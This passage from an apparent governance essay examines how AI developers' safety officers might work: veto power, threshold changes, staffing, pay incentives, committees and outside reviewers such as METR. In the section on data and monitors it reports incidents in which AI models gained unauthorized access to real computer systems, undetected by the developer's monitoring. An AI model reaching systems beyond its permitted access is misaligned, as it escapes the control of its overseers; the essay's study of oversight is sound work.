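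An officer who can only advise would do the calculation and recommend waiting. This could work well if the officer hears about the test on Tuesday and the chief executive must give the board written reasons for rejecting the advice. If the officer finds out on Thursday night, when customers already know the date, the chief executive would have a reason to keep to the plan. After an accident, the chief executive could also tell the public that the company had consulted its safety officer.

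Now suppose the release needs the officer's approval, and an outside reviewer receives the list of tests and their completion dates beforehand. An unfinished test now delays the release by default, and the launch team has to persuade the officer to release the model, where before the officer had to persuade the team to wait. The officer could let a few vetted customers use the model in the meantime. It is also harder for the officer to give in quietly, because the reviewer will see that the test wasn't done.

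This arrangement can still fail. The officer may want the launch as much as everyone else, or the reviewer may take months, as METR did. Most of the time the full test will also turn out fine, and the company will have lost several days of sales for no visible benefit. After a few such delays, other executives will start asking whether the officer is too cautious.

### Authority over the decision

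The example suggests giving the officer the power to withhold approval. The earlier evidence supports this, though not uniformly. Construction coordinators who could only advise had little effect, and banks with high-ranking risk officers had less severe losses. Infection-control nurses were effective without authority because they could show surgeons infection rates, but an AI safety officer usually has no comparable record of past harm.

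The approval should cover internal use as well as public release. Anthropic has introduced a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before employees can use it widely as an agent, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A day is enough to catch obvious problems but not to run a test that takes a week. The later reporting can also be delayed, because Anthropic's 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model start only once it has determined that the model is riskier, and its policy sets no deadline for deciding that.

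The main argument against a veto is that it concentrates judgment in one person, who may be wrong, tired or stubborn. A cautious officer could delay useful models for poor reasons, and a careless one could give everyone false confidence. The veto also makes the officer a scapegoat. Requiring the chief executive's approval as well, as Anthropic does, makes it harder to blame the officer alone, although each might rely on the other to read the evidence carefully. Letting only the board remove the officer would protect officers who make unpopular decisions, but it would also keep incompetent ones in the job longer.

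An officer who can change the rules has even more power. One threshold in Anthropic's policy used to be AI that could "significantly help" people make new kinds of biological weapons. Since May 2026 it has been AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models may give significant help with such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says it changed the wording to describe the real danger better, and the new wording may do so. But the RSO helps propose such changes and also approves the models they apply to.

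A safer design would apply a looser threshold only to models whose testing hasn't begun. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that developers should sometimes honor a threshold even when it seems pointless, because that is what a commitment is for. But strict rules can make people reluctant to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic itself argued its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Freezing the rules during a test would stop a company from changing the threshold, but someone would still have to admit that the model had crossed it.

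### Time, staff and incentives

A safety officer who has no time to read the evidence cannot make good use of a veto. The best hospital programs had one infection-control nurse for every 250 beds, while both people reported to have served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also held senior technical jobs. If the officer keeps another job, a full-time deputy should run the office and have enough staff and computing power to repeat an important test.

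GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of these goals and reports its progress, but describes them as public goals rather than firm commitments. A fixed minimum is easy to check, but a company could easily meet it with the wrong people. A large safety office might also make researchers less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes, so the heads of research and product should remain responsible for the risks their own teams create.

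The officer's pay matters as well. Suppose that waiting for the test costs the company $30 million, and that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the full test would reveal a problem that would otherwise cause $100 billion of damage:

expected damage avoided = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

Waiting is worthwhile for society. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it saves $10 million by waiting and loses $30 million, so an officer whose bonus depends on the company's profits would be rewarded for releasing the model on Friday. Bank risk officers who tried to maximize returns had a similar problem.

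A developer should not tie the officer's pay to revenue or launch dates. The drawback is that an officer who gets no credit for a successful release may object to everything, since an unnecessary delay will rarely harm the officer's record. Somebody has to weigh the benefits of useful models, but the chief executive already has strong reasons to argue for them, so it seems reasonable for the officer to concentrate on the risks.

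### A committee beside the officer

In the 2006 study, diversity committees did at least as much for women as full-time diversity staff did, which is some reason not to rely on a single safety officer. A committee of people from research, security, product and data collection could also know about problems that never reach the safety office. For example, someone who managed contractors might have asked whether the filters covered the contractors' platforms.

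Disagreement inside a company can improve its judgment. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from very low to low. Claude reviewed the assessment in 24 minutes and reported that senior people had argued on both sides. It also criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing them in more detail, partly because it was short of time.

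A committee can't replace the officer, however. One that meets monthly would probably miss the whole three-day dispute. If the committee had to vote, its members might also approve a release that none would have approved alone, because each would carry only part of the blame. Banks that had to create risk committees became no safer than other banks. A better role for the committee would be to look for overlooked dangers and question the officer's past decisions, while the officer remains responsible for each approval.

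### Data and outside monitors

Developers can count how many tests they finished before each release, how much of their traffic the filters cover, and how long they take to notice an incident, even though they can't count catastrophes the way hospitals count infections. A monthly count of blocked requests on each platform would probably have shown a suspicious zero for Anthropic's contractors.

The time a developer takes to notice an incident is especially revealing of how well its monitoring works. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's own monitoring had missed the problem. thezvi points out that the company discovered it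 only during a large review of past tests, prompted by an accident at OpenAI.

A developer that searches harder for incidents will find more of them, just as a hospital that searches harder for infections will. If the officer's pay depends on a low count, the easiest way to lower the count is to stop looking. Incident counts are therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about than for grading the officer. Someone outside the company should also be able to check the counts against the original records, as SENIC's researchers did when they went back to patients' records.

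An outside monitor is well suited to do this. Job tests did much less harm at companies that answered to a federal agency, and METR found errors in Anthropic's evidence that the company's internal review had missed. Under its current policy, Anthropic avoids reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish any concerns, including about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

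The monitor should see the evidence before the company makes its decision. Some members of Congress went further and asked, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing the July incidents. Waiting would give the review much more influence, but it would let a slow reviewer stop a company's work for months. A fixed deadline would limit the delay but might make the review superficial.

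Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to METR, so a danger that METR overlooks could go unnoticed at both. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organizations do this kind of review yet. GovAI replies that a promise to work with outside reviewers would encourage people to create them. More access also creates more opportunities for secrets to leak, the risk OpenAI cited when it fired the three researchers.

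### How far does the earlier evidence apply?

Companies promote people all the time and count their managers every year, which let researchers compare hundreds of workplaces over decades. Nothing similar is possible for AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a good officer halves it. Using the same formula as for workplace injuries:

years of data needed in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 + 0.005) / (0.010 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

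A study would need that many years of data from developers with such an officer and the same number from developers without one. GovAI counted 12 companies with safety frameworks in early 2026, so they would take almost 800 years to produce the 9,400 years of data needed (9,400 / 12). Researchers will have to study smaller failures instead, such as late tests and missing filters. These are worth preventing anyway, but an officer who is good at preventing them won't necessarily recognize a new kind of danger.

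The number of people involved also differs greatly. The average workplace in the 2006 study had about 87 managers, so an officer could make a measurable difference by changing the minds of a few. At an AI developer, a handful of executives make the most important decisions. The officer has the advantage of being able to attend every important meeting and read every report. But one bad relationship with the chief executive could make the arrangement useless, and an average across hundreds of companies can't predict whether that will happen at a particular one.

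Finally, the officer may be a founder with a large share of the company. In January 2026, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had an estimated fortune of about $3.7 billion, and all of them had pledged to give away 80 percent, Fortune (2026) reported. If most of that fortune is Anthropic stock, a delay that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost a co-founder:

0.01 × $3.7 billion = $37 million

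After the pledge, the co-founder would personally lose about $7 million, and the causes the founder cares about would lose the other $30 million. A founder wouldn't necessarily approve a dangerous model for money, and is harder to ignore or fire than an ordinary employee. But the infection-control nurses and diversity managers in the earlier studies had no such stake in the decisions they questioned. A board that wants a founder's influence without relying entirely on the founder's judgment could appoint a deputy who owns no stock and can take objections directly to the directors.
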